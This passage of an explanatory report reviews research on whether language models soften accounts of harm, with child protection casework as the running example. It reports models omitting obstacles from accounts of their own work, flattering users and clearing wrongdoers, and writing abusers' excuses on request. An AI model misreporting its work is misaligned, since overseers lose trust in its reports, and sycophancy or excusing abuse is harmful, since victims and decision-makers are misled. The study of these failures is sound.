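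Their way of counting makes small changes look large. They divided the change in each text's sentiment score by the size of its original score and counted anything above 20 per cent as a shift. If the original score is close to zero, one altered adjective can produce a huge percentage. The mean shift was an increase of more than 600 per cent, while the median was a decrease of about 15 per cent.

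Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, examined edits of one of the same essay collections, about self-driving cars, and reached a different conclusion. They counted words associated with various emotions and found that the edits increased positive language by 37 to 54 per cent and negative language by 24 to 38 per cent. If the edits had simply made the essays more neutral, both would have fallen. In one example, the model removed the essay's mention of the drawbacks of self-driving cars, which is softening by omission if the drawbacks include danger to people. Word counts alone cannot show how common this was, because good news can also contain negative words, as in "These cars prevent fatal crashes".

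A model can also make a story sound worse than a human writer does. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 older systems for framing, meaning wording or emphasis that steers the reader towards one interpretation. Several of the larger models framed the news more often than the BBC's summaries did. One human summary stated that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system's version read that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". The study recorded only whether framing was present, so its totals cannot show whether the models more often made events look better or worse.

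### Doubts that disappear

Newer models also often make uncertain statements sound more certain, which affects accounts of harm. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences. The models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and also rewrote them as news. They paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and then simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Its judgments matched the average view of a group of human raters better than a typical individual rater's did, although the raters often disagreed with one another.

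The models changed the expressed certainty in 12.5 to 75.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiologist had written that lung disease might explain a feature of a chest X-ray, and a model's paraphrase presented the disease as the explanation. Llama 3.3, however, lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the radiology sentences. GPT-5.4, a larger model tested separately, lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it when rewriting science as news.

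Greater certainty can make harm look better or worse, depending on the statement:

- "The bruises may be from an adult's grip" becomes "The bruises are from an adult's grip". The evidence against the family now looks stronger than it is.
- "The fall may have been an accident" becomes "The fall was an accident". A possible innocent explanation has become a fact, and the reader may stop asking questions.

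Belem and colleagues did not record which kind of statement gained more certainty, so their results do not show whether the changes leaned towards severity or mildness. The results do help explain the minority of news summaries that became more negative, since Xia and colleagues found that weakened hedging was one way fear increased.

Repetition can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences once, about 20 per cent sounded more certain. After it had paraphrased its own output four more times, 40 per cent did. In the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. This matters for case files, which people often summarise more than once, from the first note to the report and then to the manager's briefing. By the third version, an explanation first recorded as "may have been an accident" could be presented as agreed fact.

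Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the imbalance between increases and decreases in certainty but did not make the rewrites reliable. With this and two other instructions, the models still changed the certainty of about 40 per cent of the scientific findings. Increases and decreases were then roughly equal, so anyone who checked only the average change would miss these errors.

### When a model reports on its own work

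Models now carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing software, and then report on what they did. In these reports, the bad news is the model's own failure.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

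An omission of this kind could easily affect a protective assessment. Suppose a social worker asks for a summary of five referrals about a child, and one file will not open. If the model summarises the other four without mentioning the fifth, the summary may be accurate in every sentence, but the social worker will not know there is another allegation to read.

The omissions that OpenAI found may come from how models are rewarded rather than from a tendency to soften bad news. Developers train models partly by rewarding completed tasks. If the grader relies on the model's own report, a report that omits the missing file may earn a higher score than an honest one. Softening an account of a stepfather's violence brings no such advantage, because his behaviour has no bearing on whether the model completed its task. A rater might still prefer a gentle account of the violence for its tone.

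A model might also fail to mention the missing file for the same reason it leaves mitigating context out of a news story, which is that the detail doesn't fit the main line of the summary. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models could usually have reported the obstacles, but it doesn't show why they left them out.

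To help separate the two explanations, researchers could ask a model to report on the same failed task twice, presenting the record once as its own work and once as another program's. If the model mentioned that the file was missing only when reporting on the other program, rewards for apparent success would be the more likely cause. If it left this out of both reports, the problem would lie in how the model summarises, and there would be more reason to expect the same omissions in a child's file.

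## Do models excuse wrongdoers, and does it depend on who is asking?

People often describe their own bad behaviour to a chatbot and ask whether they were wrong. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, gave GPT-4o a post by someone who had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. The model told the writer they were not in the wrong and added, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". This is charitable reframing, because it describes littering as an attempt to clean up. But the litterer was also the user, so the model may have been flattering its user. A social worker who asks for a summary of a file is not the person accused in it, so a model that flatters the social worker would not necessarily excuse the accused.

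### Saving the user's face

The rubbish example comes from the first version of ELEPHANT, a test of "social sycophancy", which means protecting the user's "face" more than the situation warrants. "Face" is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants others to accept. Earlier tests checked whether a model would agree with a user's false statement, for example that Nice is the capital of France. Social sycophancy is broader, because a model can show it even if the user has stated no belief.

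In the final version, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measured four behaviours in 11 models:

- **Validation** is emotional reassurance. One user wanted to be paid for "emotional labor" after a week of helping with a sibling and looking after the house. GPT-4o found it understandable that the user was upset.
- **Indirectness** is hedging where the user needs a clear answer. A user had kept asking someone out for almost two months while she dodged the question. A human reader called this desperate and creepy, but a Llama model answered "Not necessarily" and added that it was natural to develop feelings.
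- **Accepting the user's framing** means leaving a doubtful assumption unchallenged. A user called their parents "enablers" because a younger brother was "borderline overweight". Another Llama model treated this as concern for the boy's well-being.
- **Moral sycophancy** is taking whichever side the user is on. A mother had told her daughter, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid". GPT-4o cleared the mother when she told the story, and cleared the daughter when she told it.

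When responding to general requests for advice, the models validated the user in 72 per cent of answers, compared with 22 per cent for human advisers. They were indirect in 84 per cent of answers, compared with 21 per cent for the humans, and accepted the user's framing in 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83 per cent of the time.

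Much of what these scores flag isn't softening. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a rival test, objects that the validation score flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even when the reply that follows is correct and independent. A social worker can tell a father "I can see you're exhausted" and still report exactly what he did. The framing score has a similar weakness, because it was also high for correct replies when their style varied. For a case file, it matters more whether the model reaches the wrong verdict.

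### Forum readers as judges

To tell whether a model has wrongly excused someone, researchers need a verdict that doesn't come from the model. Most of them take it from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with standard abbreviations that blame the writer, the other party, everyone or no one, and they vote on one another's replies. The verdict is the one given in the reply with the most votes.

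Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a forum whose users had judged the writers to be at fault. On average, the models answered that the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone. Most answers took no explicit position on the action, but 47 per cent of those that did endorsed it.

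The forum's verdict is a weak standard in some ways. Its readers hear only one side, although this matters less here than in a court because the model reads the same post. Cheng and colleagues note that the human answers probably reflect American norms, and the most popular reply may have won only narrowly.

A bigger problem is that every writer in this set was at fault, so the only mistake a model could make was to be too lenient. A program that tossed a coin would have cleared half of them. To interpret the 51 per cent, readers also need to know how often the same models clear people whom the forum cleared. A rate of 95 per cent would mean that their threshold for blaming anyone is too high, while a rate of 51 per cent would mean that they can't tell the two groups apart. The first version of ELEPHANT allows this comparison because it included 2,000 posts of each kind. On average, the eight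 models it tested wrongly cleared 42 per cent of the writers at fault, with individual rates from 18 to 65 per cent.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues also tested how sycophancy affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that had been made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Those who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, a preference that training could reward. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict. In a case file, leaving out the other person would soften the account, and that person could be the one who was harmed.

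### Newer models, chat apps and the wording of the question

Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, which lets software send text directly to a model, while most people use a chat app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the two for four more recent models, using 1,000 of ELEPHANT's at-fault posts and 1,000 pairs of opposing stories. The table gives the share of results that counted as sycophantic, across all four behaviours.

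| Model | Chat app | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

DeepSeek's reversal came mostly from moral sycophancy. DeepSeek cleared both sides of a conflict in 82.3 per cent of pairs through the programming interface but in 43.0 per cent in the app. Companies add their own instructions to their apps, often to make conversations warmer, and these may explain the higher rates for the other three models, but the experiment could not identify the cause. Because results differed between the interface and the app, a council can't assume that a model tested in one setting will behave the same way in another. The child protection worker in Victoria used the ChatGPT website, for instance, whereas the Disclosure and Barring Service built a model into its own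 software.

Instructions from the user or developer also affect how often a model excuses wrongdoers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on 1,591 pairs of opposing stories. With no special instructions, it cleared both sides in 24.6 per cent of pairs, about half the average for ELEPHANT's 11 older models. Telling it to put accuracy before agreement lowered the figure only to 19.4 per cent, while telling it to agree as much as possible raised it to 62.7 per cent. The accuracy instruction had a larger effect on framing, reducing the share of answers to ELEPHANT's other questions that accepted the user's assumptions from 50.5 to 20.3 per cent. DeepSeek's results show that newer models are not all improving in the same way.

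Users can also change a model's answer without meaning to. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine downloadable models eight versions of the same situations. The models often sided with the user more when the user asked for reassurance or expressed distress, and tended to do so less when the prompt raised a contrary view or asked for an independent judgment.

The largest change came when the prompt did not ask for a verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on forum posts chosen to include a balance of verdicts. When the prompt required a verdict followed by an explanation, the models put the blame on the writer alone in 38.2 per cent of cases. When they received only the post, with no instructions, the figure fell to 9.2 per cent. They gave no verdict in 21 per cent of these cases, and many answers offered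 sympathy and practical advice instead. Another model sorted these free answers into verdicts. Two people who checked a sample agreed on the exact category only 66 per cent of the time, but they agreed on whether the answer blamed the writer 89 per cent of the time.

In practice, a social worker who types "write this up" has not asked the model for a judgment, and may get a less explicit one than a colleague who asks "Is this child in danger, and from whom?"

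### When the user is the investigator

In nearly all these tests, the user is the wrongdoer, whereas in a protective or adversarial assessment the user is usually the investigator. A sycophantic model would then agree with the investigator, and if the investigator suspects abuse, the draft could be harsher than the evidence supports.

The case of Mia, the six-year-old with the bruised arm, shows the difference. Suppose three people ask a model about it, and nobody disputes the facts:

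- Her stepfather writes: "My stepdaughter wet the bed, so I grabbed and shook her. She has four round bruises, and her mum is keeping her off school until it doesn't show. Was I really out of line?"
- Her father writes: "My daughter has four round bruises. Her stepfather grabbed and shook her because she wet the bed, and her mum is keeping her off school until it doesn't show. He's dangerous, isn't he?"
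- A duty social worker pastes in the same facts and writes: "Summarise this referral and give a risk level."

| Who is asking | Sycophancy predicts | A general charitable tendency predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The stepfather | Too mild | Too mild |
| The father | Too harsh | Too mild |
| The social worker | No consistent direction | Too mild |

Both explanations predict the same answer to the stepfather, so tests in which the wrongdoer asks can't separate them. The father's question can separate them, but if a model has both tendencies, they may partly cancel in its answer to him and make that answer look accurate. The social worker's request is the closest to real casework. If the model softens its answer there too, sycophancy is an unlikely cause, provided the social worker hasn't hinted at the answer they want.

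This comparison works only if the facts are undisputed. Otherwise, a confession from the stepfather is stronger evidence than an accusation from the father, and a good assessor would treat them differently.

Officials often hint at the conclusion they want. "I think we need to remove this child" may prompt a more severe summary than "Can we close this one?" A model may even take a request for a "balanced" report as a request for a gentler one. Sycophancy can therefore soften a file when the official seems to want a reason to do nothing.

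Direct evidence shows that sycophancy can make a model harsher. Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user about liking or disliking the piece. When the user claimed to like it, the feedback became more positive in 94.7 per cent of the comparisons that showed a difference. When the user claimed to dislike it, the feedback became more positive in only 2.2 per cent and more negative in the rest. The study did not use case files, but an investigator who tells the model about a suspicion might get the same effect.

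### Experiments that change the teller

ELEPHANT tests moral sycophancy by showing models the same conflict from each side. It takes 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared of blame and pairs each with a GPT-4o rewrite from the wrongdoer's point of view. On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of the pairs. Cheng and colleagues treat this as sycophancy because a consistent judge would side with only one narrator.

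A general charitable tendency could produce the same result. The models had to answer either "at fault" or "not at fault", so a model that rated nobody's conduct as very wrong would answer "not at fault" for both tellers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by also asking whether the person who isn't telling the story was at fault. A sycophantic model would blame that person, while a charitable one would excuse them too.

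*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, found that 52 per cent of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though the rate remained substantial. If a rewrite dropped the detail that put the wrongdoer in the wrong, "not at fault" may have been the right answer to the story the model received.

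Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested something closer to a neutral official's account by rewriting forum posts in the third person, about "the main person". This changed 27.3 per cent of the verdicts, while trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5 per cent. With the third-person versions, the models less often blamed one party alone and more often blamed everyone or no one. Shared blame is harsher on the victim and can also soften an account of violence, as when the police gatekeeper in Devon and Cornwall wrote that "an argument develops" between a husband and the wife he had injured.

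However, the switch from first to third person may not have caused most of this. When the researchers kept the first person and removed only the forum's language, 21.3 per cent of verdicts still changed. The third-person accounts also included only what the original writer chose to tell, whereas an official would usually hear from more than one side.

Another of their results doesn't fit simple sycophancy. When writers added that they had done nothing wrong, the share the models judged solely at fault rose by 1.9 percentage points. The models seem to have treated this denial as a reason for suspicion.

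*What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in March 2025 on situations with no clear answer, such as a supervisor who has turned cold. Twelve prompts were in the first person and 12 in the third. The models built on the teller's own interpretation in 36 per cent of first-person cases and 19 per cent of third-person ones, as sycophancy predicts. But they sometimes replaced a worry with an innocent explanation. When one prompt raised a student's fear that a teacher had a low opinion of them, Claude dismissed the worry as "probably reading too much into it". This reading is charitable to the absent teacher and contradicts the suspicion in the prompt. The models substituted another explanation, innocent or not, in 17 per cent of third-person cases and 8 per cent of first-person ones. These differences are suggestive at best, because there were only 72 answers and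 one researcher coded them.

In a related experiment, *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had GPT-4o judge a set of dilemmas from different points of view. Its average moral score was 3.30 when it imagined being the narrator, 1.82 as the narrator's opponent and 2.72 as an outsider. Asking a model to write "from the family's perspective" may therefore change its judgment as well as its tone.

None of these experiments gave a model a record of abuse and an official's request, so they leave the last row of the table above untested.

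### Writing a perpetrator's excuses

Violent partners often excuse themselves by playing down the injury or blaming the victim. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested whether chatbots would write such excuses on request. They sent 1,600 prompts to each of six systems in December 2025. Each prompt asked for a short first-person message justifying digital abuse of a woman, such as tracking her location or threatening to expose her secrets. The prompts varied the woman's relationship to the man, whether she had ever consented, and how strongly she had resisted.

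Four of the systems, from Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and Google, refused fewer than 1 per cent of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96.6 per cent. These figures measure how often the systems comply with a harmful request. That a system writes an excuse when a user asks for one does not show that it would excuse the man in a report about him.

The second part of the study is more relevant to case files. Lyu and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the victim, with a label such as "my wife" in one version and "a stranger" in the other. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often for the intimate labels, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The pairs came mainly from situations where a system had already complied at least once, so the ratios don't describe ordinary use.

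If a model treats surveillance as less harmful when the target is "my wife", it could do the same in a risk assessment, where most of the people are related. But the systems may instead have learned to refuse requests that resemble stalking by strangers, without judging abuse by a husband to be milder. A direct test would be to give a model the same incident under each label and ask how serious it was.

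Claude rarely failed to refuse, and in 43 of the 54 cases where it did, it gave a warning as well as the excuse. The sampled answers typically began by calling the behaviour wrong or possibly illegal, then charitably reframed it as openness or care within a committed relationship, and ended with the justification. A supervisor who checked only whether a text mentioned the harm would have passed such answers.

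All six systems refused almost everything once the researchers added a preamble that cited the European Union's directive on violence against women and said outputs supporting such abuse would count as harmful. This was close to an instruction to refuse, so the refusals are weak evidence that the systems had recognised the abuse all along. When their answers were criticised afterwards, ChatGPT and Claude conceded the harm every time, but in new conversations they wrote at least 96 per cent of the same excuses again.

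Models may also blame victims. Peleg-Koriat, Klar-Chalamish and colleagues examined this in *Reproduced by the Machine* (2026), using cases in which someone had shared intimate images without consent. They looked for rape myths, which are false beliefs that shift responsibility from the offender to the victim, such as the idea that she brought it on herself. According to Lyu and colleagues, the scenarios varied the survivor's involvement, the length of the relationship and how widely the images had spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least prone to victim-blaming, according to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, but that ranking does not show how often any model blamed a victim.

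Sycophancy would not easily explain victim-blaming if the victim were asking, because a sycophantic model would take her side. Victim-blaming may also be a separate fault from willingness to write excuses. Gemini 3 Flash, a different model from the same company, wrote 99 per cent of the excuses that Lyu and colleagues requested.

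## Are the grades and risk levels that models give too mild?

A model that refuses to write an abuser's excuses may still rate the abuse as less serious than an expert would. Ratings are easier to check than prose because each one is a single word or number. If experts have rated the same cases, researchers can count how often a model's rating is too low and how often it is too high. They need both counts, because a model could avoid one of these errors entirely by giving every case the highest or lowest rating.

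### Partner violence without an answer key

For *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) collected 475 posts from a relationship advice forum on Reddit. Each post had one identifiable victim and one perpetrator, and stated the gender of both. The researchers made four versions of every post by changing pronouns, names and similar details. They then asked four models whether each version described partner violence, with "yes", "no" and "unclear" as the allowed answers. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

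| Model | Woman abuses man | Man abuses woman | Woman abuses woman | Man abuses man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT model | 12.2% | 16.2% | 14.8% | 17.1% |
| Grok 3 | 16.4% | 19.7% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 31.5% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 30.6% | 31.1% | 40.1% | 36.3% |

The largest differences are between models. In the version with two women, Llama 4 found partner violence in about 190 posts and OpenAI's model in about 70. At least one of them was badly wrong, but the study can't show which, because no expert had labelled the posts. The OpenAI model could have missed most of the violence, or Llama could have raised 120 or more false alarms.

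The models' other answers contain a hint of softening. In posts where a woman abused a man, the OpenAI model found emotional abuse 26.4 per cent of the time but partner violence only 12.2 per cent of the time, although the researchers' definition of partner violence includes psychological harm. Grok 3 and Gemini 3 had similar gaps, while Llama 4 had almost none. A model that recognises the abuse but doesn't call it violence makes the case look milder. But the questionnaire may have caused part of the gap, because the models could answer "unclear" about partner violence but had to choose yes or no about emotional abuse.

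When the victim was a man, all four models answered "yes" less often if a woman had abused him than if another man had. The story was otherwise the same, so the models seem to have required more evidence against a woman. This did not hold for female victims, where Llama 4 answered "yes" much more often when the perpetrator was also a woman. Changing someone's gender can also change the danger, because a shove from a much stronger person is more likely to injure.

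Gemini's results are less trustworthy than the others. Its figures for two women and for two men are identical on all ten questions that Prama and colleagues asked, which suggests a mistake in the data.

### Advice that leaves out the danger

Some abusers use phones, trackers and shared accounts to watch or harass their partners. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions about such abuse from forums and earlier research. They put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots built for people in abusive relationships, Ruth and Aimee. Experts checked 268 answers against guidance from organisations that support victims.

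The experts called an answer unsafe if following it could endanger the victim. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unsafe answers of the four, at 54 per cent, and Aimee had the highest, at 74 per cent. GPT-4o had been prompted to put the victim's safety first.

Most of the safety problems were omissions. The experts noted 88 times that an answer should have warned the victim not to alert the abuser while gathering evidence, and 80 times that it should have warned that a change, such as a new password, could provoke him to do something worse. An answer that explains how to remove spyware without this second warning makes the situation look less dangerous than it is. In 21 cases, a model recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, against spyware, stolen accounts or online harassment. A VPN doesn't stop any of these, so the advice may falsely reassure the victim.

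Some of the errors exaggerated the danger. In ten cases, a model listed static on phone calls, strange text messages or pop-up adverts as signs of spyware. The researchers, some of whom work with victims, had not found these to be reliable signs. A woman who trusted such a list might wrongly conclude that her partner was spying on her.

Prakash and colleagues did not calculate a false alarm rate or ask the models how dangerous each situation was. A model that omits the warning about provoking the abuser might still rate the case as high risk if asked. The two general models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may give better advice.

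### Seeing progress in a case file

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) studied real child welfare records and reports errors in both directions. The researchers worked with a large Canadian agency that wanted to know whether families were following their service plans, which list agreed activities such as learning to control one's anger. They used a small version of Llama 3.1 that could run on local computers, so the records didn't have to be sent elsewhere. The model summarised each of 6,031 case notes, then decided whether the summary indicated progress or work on an activity in the plan. One researcher labelled all the notes by hand and consulted agency staff about the unclear ones.

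| Length of case | Model reported progress or work where there was none | Model missed progress or work |
|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model was much more likely to report progress that hadn't happened than to miss real progress. A manager who relied on its labels would overestimate how much families were doing of what they had agreed to do. The errors were more common in long cases, where the original problems had often escalated into new ones that the plan did not cover. The model often labelled notes about these new events as work on the plan. This resembles charitable reframing because it treats evidence that a family's situation is getting worse as evidence that the family is cooperating.

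The model's mistakes may have had little to do with a preference for good news, though. If a plan mentioned safety or support, the model tended to accept any note that did too. The researchers had also removed people's names, so the model could credit one parent with something another person had done. It also missed some relevant notes. For example, it failed to connect the term "Form 1" with mental health care in a note that a mother was in hospital and had been "put on a Form 1".

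Some labels were doubtful because agency staff could not always agree whether a note counted, for example when a social worker reluctantly mediated between two parents whose plan called for a professional mediator. The labels also don't measure how much danger a child was in, so the percentages are not error rates for judging risk.

### Avoiding both ends of the scale

Central tendency is the habit of avoiding the highest and lowest ratings on a scale. People easily mistake it for leniency because both make the worst cases look milder. Suppose two assessors, one lenient and one who avoids both ends of the scale, rate five children from 1 (almost no concern) to 5 (immediate danger).

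| Case | Sound rating | Lenient assessor | Assessor who avoids both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, with four round bruises and a mother who hides her | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| A young child often left alone overnight | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A child who often comes to school hungry | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A child who has missed several dental appointments | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A child who scraped a knee in front of a teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 |

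Both assessors give Mia a 4. A researcher who tested them only on cases as serious as hers would call both lenient. The scraped knee distinguishes them, because only the second assessor rates it too high. That assessor's errors also cancel out, so the average of the five ratings is correct even though the rating for the child in most danger is too low. Telling both assessors to be stricter would help the first but would make the second raise even more false alarms.

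Models showed this pattern when scoring a medical test of thinking and perception. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). A low score may indicate dementia or another impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), four models scored 597 drawings by older Americans, about 100 at each score level.

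GPT-5 gave a score of 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a score of 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet used the lowest and highest scores even less. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score 92 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't show how often it misjudged the worst drawings.

Some of this would happen with any imperfect assessor. A drawing that deserves a 0 can't score lower, so any error in its score makes it look better. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image-recognition program they had trained on clock drawings. The program scored 25.6 per cent of the drawings too close to the middle, while GPT-5 did so for 34.0 per cent. Ordinary error thus explains much, but not all, of the pattern.

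GPT-5 also seems to have had different problems at the two ends of the scale. It gave a 0 to about a third of the unrecognisable drawings but to only 2 of the 100 that deserved a 1, so it could tell the two groups apart but was too reluctant to give the lowest score. It gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved one and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues interpret these figures as reluctance to give extreme scores, but giving a 5 more often to the slightly worse drawings means that GPT-5 failed to tell those two groups apart.

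Two results suggest that the models' high scores for the worst drawings did not come from kindness to patients. First, the models also marked down the best drawings. Second, when the researchers removed all medical language from the prompt and described the task as rating image quality, GPT-5 still scored most of the worst drawings too high and gave the right score to only 5 per cent of the best, down from 22 per cent. It did better when shown 30 scored examples, giving the right score to 52 per cent of the best drawings but only 41 per cent of the worst, up from 35.

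Zhang and colleagues also counted a score of 3 or less as possible impairment, which allows a calculation of both kinds of error.

| Assessor | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 72% |
| Trained image program | 9% | 15% |

Moving a drawing from 0 to 1 does not change the decision, because both scores count as impaired, but moving a good drawing from 4 to 3 does. The models that made the worst drawings look better therefore produced many more false alarms than false reassurances. In child protection, the cut-off for urgent action may be near the dangerous end. If a service sends someone the same day only for a 5, an assessor who gives Mia a 4 leaves her at home without a visit that day. The same scoring habit can therefore produce mostly false alarms in one service and mostly false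 reassurance in another, depending on the cut-off.

### Grades for scientific papers

In peer review, experts look for faults in a submitted paper and recommend whether a conference or journal should accept it. This kind of assessment has an unusually good public record. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and decisions, including those for rejected papers, so researchers can compare a model's grades with the ones people gave.

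In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models each review the same 300 submissions to the 2026 conference, with the same instructions. The organisers had rejected 100 of the papers, accepted 100 as posters, and selected 100 of the strongest for talks. The permitted grades were the even numbers from 0 to 10, with 4 just below the standard for acceptance and 6 just above it. The table gives the median grades, which for the human reviewers are medians of each paper's average grade.

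| Papers | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Accepted as posters | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Accepted as talks | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini was clearly lenient. Its typical grade for a rejected paper was above the standard for acceptance, and it gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8, which means "accept, good paper". It still graded accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Its main fault was its threshold, so someone using its grades could correct part of the error by requiring more than a 6.

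GPT-5.4 and Claude were not detectably milder than human reviewers on the rejected papers or the posters, and they were harsher on the papers chosen for talks. None of the three models gave a 0 or a 10, though human reviewers gave both. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, this narrower range lowered the grades of the best papers without raising those of the rejected papers overall. Unlike the human grades, none of the models' grades distinguished the talks from the posters.

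The instructions came partly from ICLR's guide for reviewers and included the advice to "be positive and constructive" when summarising a paper's contribution. This advice might have made all the reviews a little kinder, but it can't explain why Gemini was more generous than the other two models, since all three received it.

Older or smaller models were more lenient. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), three models reviewed 50 submissions to the same conference, in the versions that the human reviewers had seen. The human reviewers gave the papers an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and Llama 4 Scout and a Qwen3 model each averaged 7.9.

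GPT-5, Llama and Qwen all graded leniently, but GPT-5 was better at distinguishing good papers from bad ones. Its grades correlated moderately with human grades, and it gave accepted papers 0.87 points more than rejected ones, compared with 1.53 points for people. Llama gave accepted and rejected papers almost the same average grade, 8.00 and 8.03, and Qwen's grades were nearly as uninformative. A higher pass mark could therefore make GPT-5's grades more useful, but not Llama's or Qwen's.

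GPT-5 graded the ICLR papers higher than human reviewers did, even though it mentioned more of the papers' weaknesses. Its reviews included 52 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a typical human review included 27 per cent of those raised by the others. When Fichtl and colleagues corrected for the number of criticisms, GPT-5 and the human reviewers covered about the same share. GPT-5's reviews were more than seven times as long, and a typical one made 36 separate points, both good and bad, compared with 11 in a human review, so an editor could easily miss a fatal flaw among them. A risk assessment could soften evidence in the same way, by mentioning bruises in a long list of minor concerns and then rating the risk "medium".

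The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 don't prove that OpenAI's newer model is stricter. The two studies used different papers and prompts, and Fichtl and colleagues had the models fill in the review form one field at a time.

Telling a model to be strict does not always stop it from grading too generously. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers from two earlier conferences. They told it to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths. For each possible grade, they also gave it an example paper that had received that grade from every human reviewer, and told it to award the grade only if the new paper was at least as good as the example. GPT-5-mini still graded weaker papers higher than people had, while its grades for strong papers were closer to the human ones. This pattern is the most worrying for protective assessment, because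 the model is most lenient when the evidence is worst.

But human grades are an unreliable standard. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees judged the same papers independently. One committee would have rejected about 57 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. A model that disagrees with a single decision may therefore be right. A consistent gap between the model's grades and the reviewers' across hundreds of papers is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that the model is more generous than the reviewers it was compared with, who may be too harsh.

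Models can also grade writing about harm harshly. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), model reviewers graded 100 human-written papers and a set of model-written papers on the same topics. The human-written papers whose abstracts used more words such as "risk", "bias" and "limitations" received lower grades. The reviewers may have penalized frank discussion of problems, or the papers may have been weaker for other reasons. People had given middling grades to some of the papers that the model reviewers repeatedly rejected, and a conference had accepted one of them.

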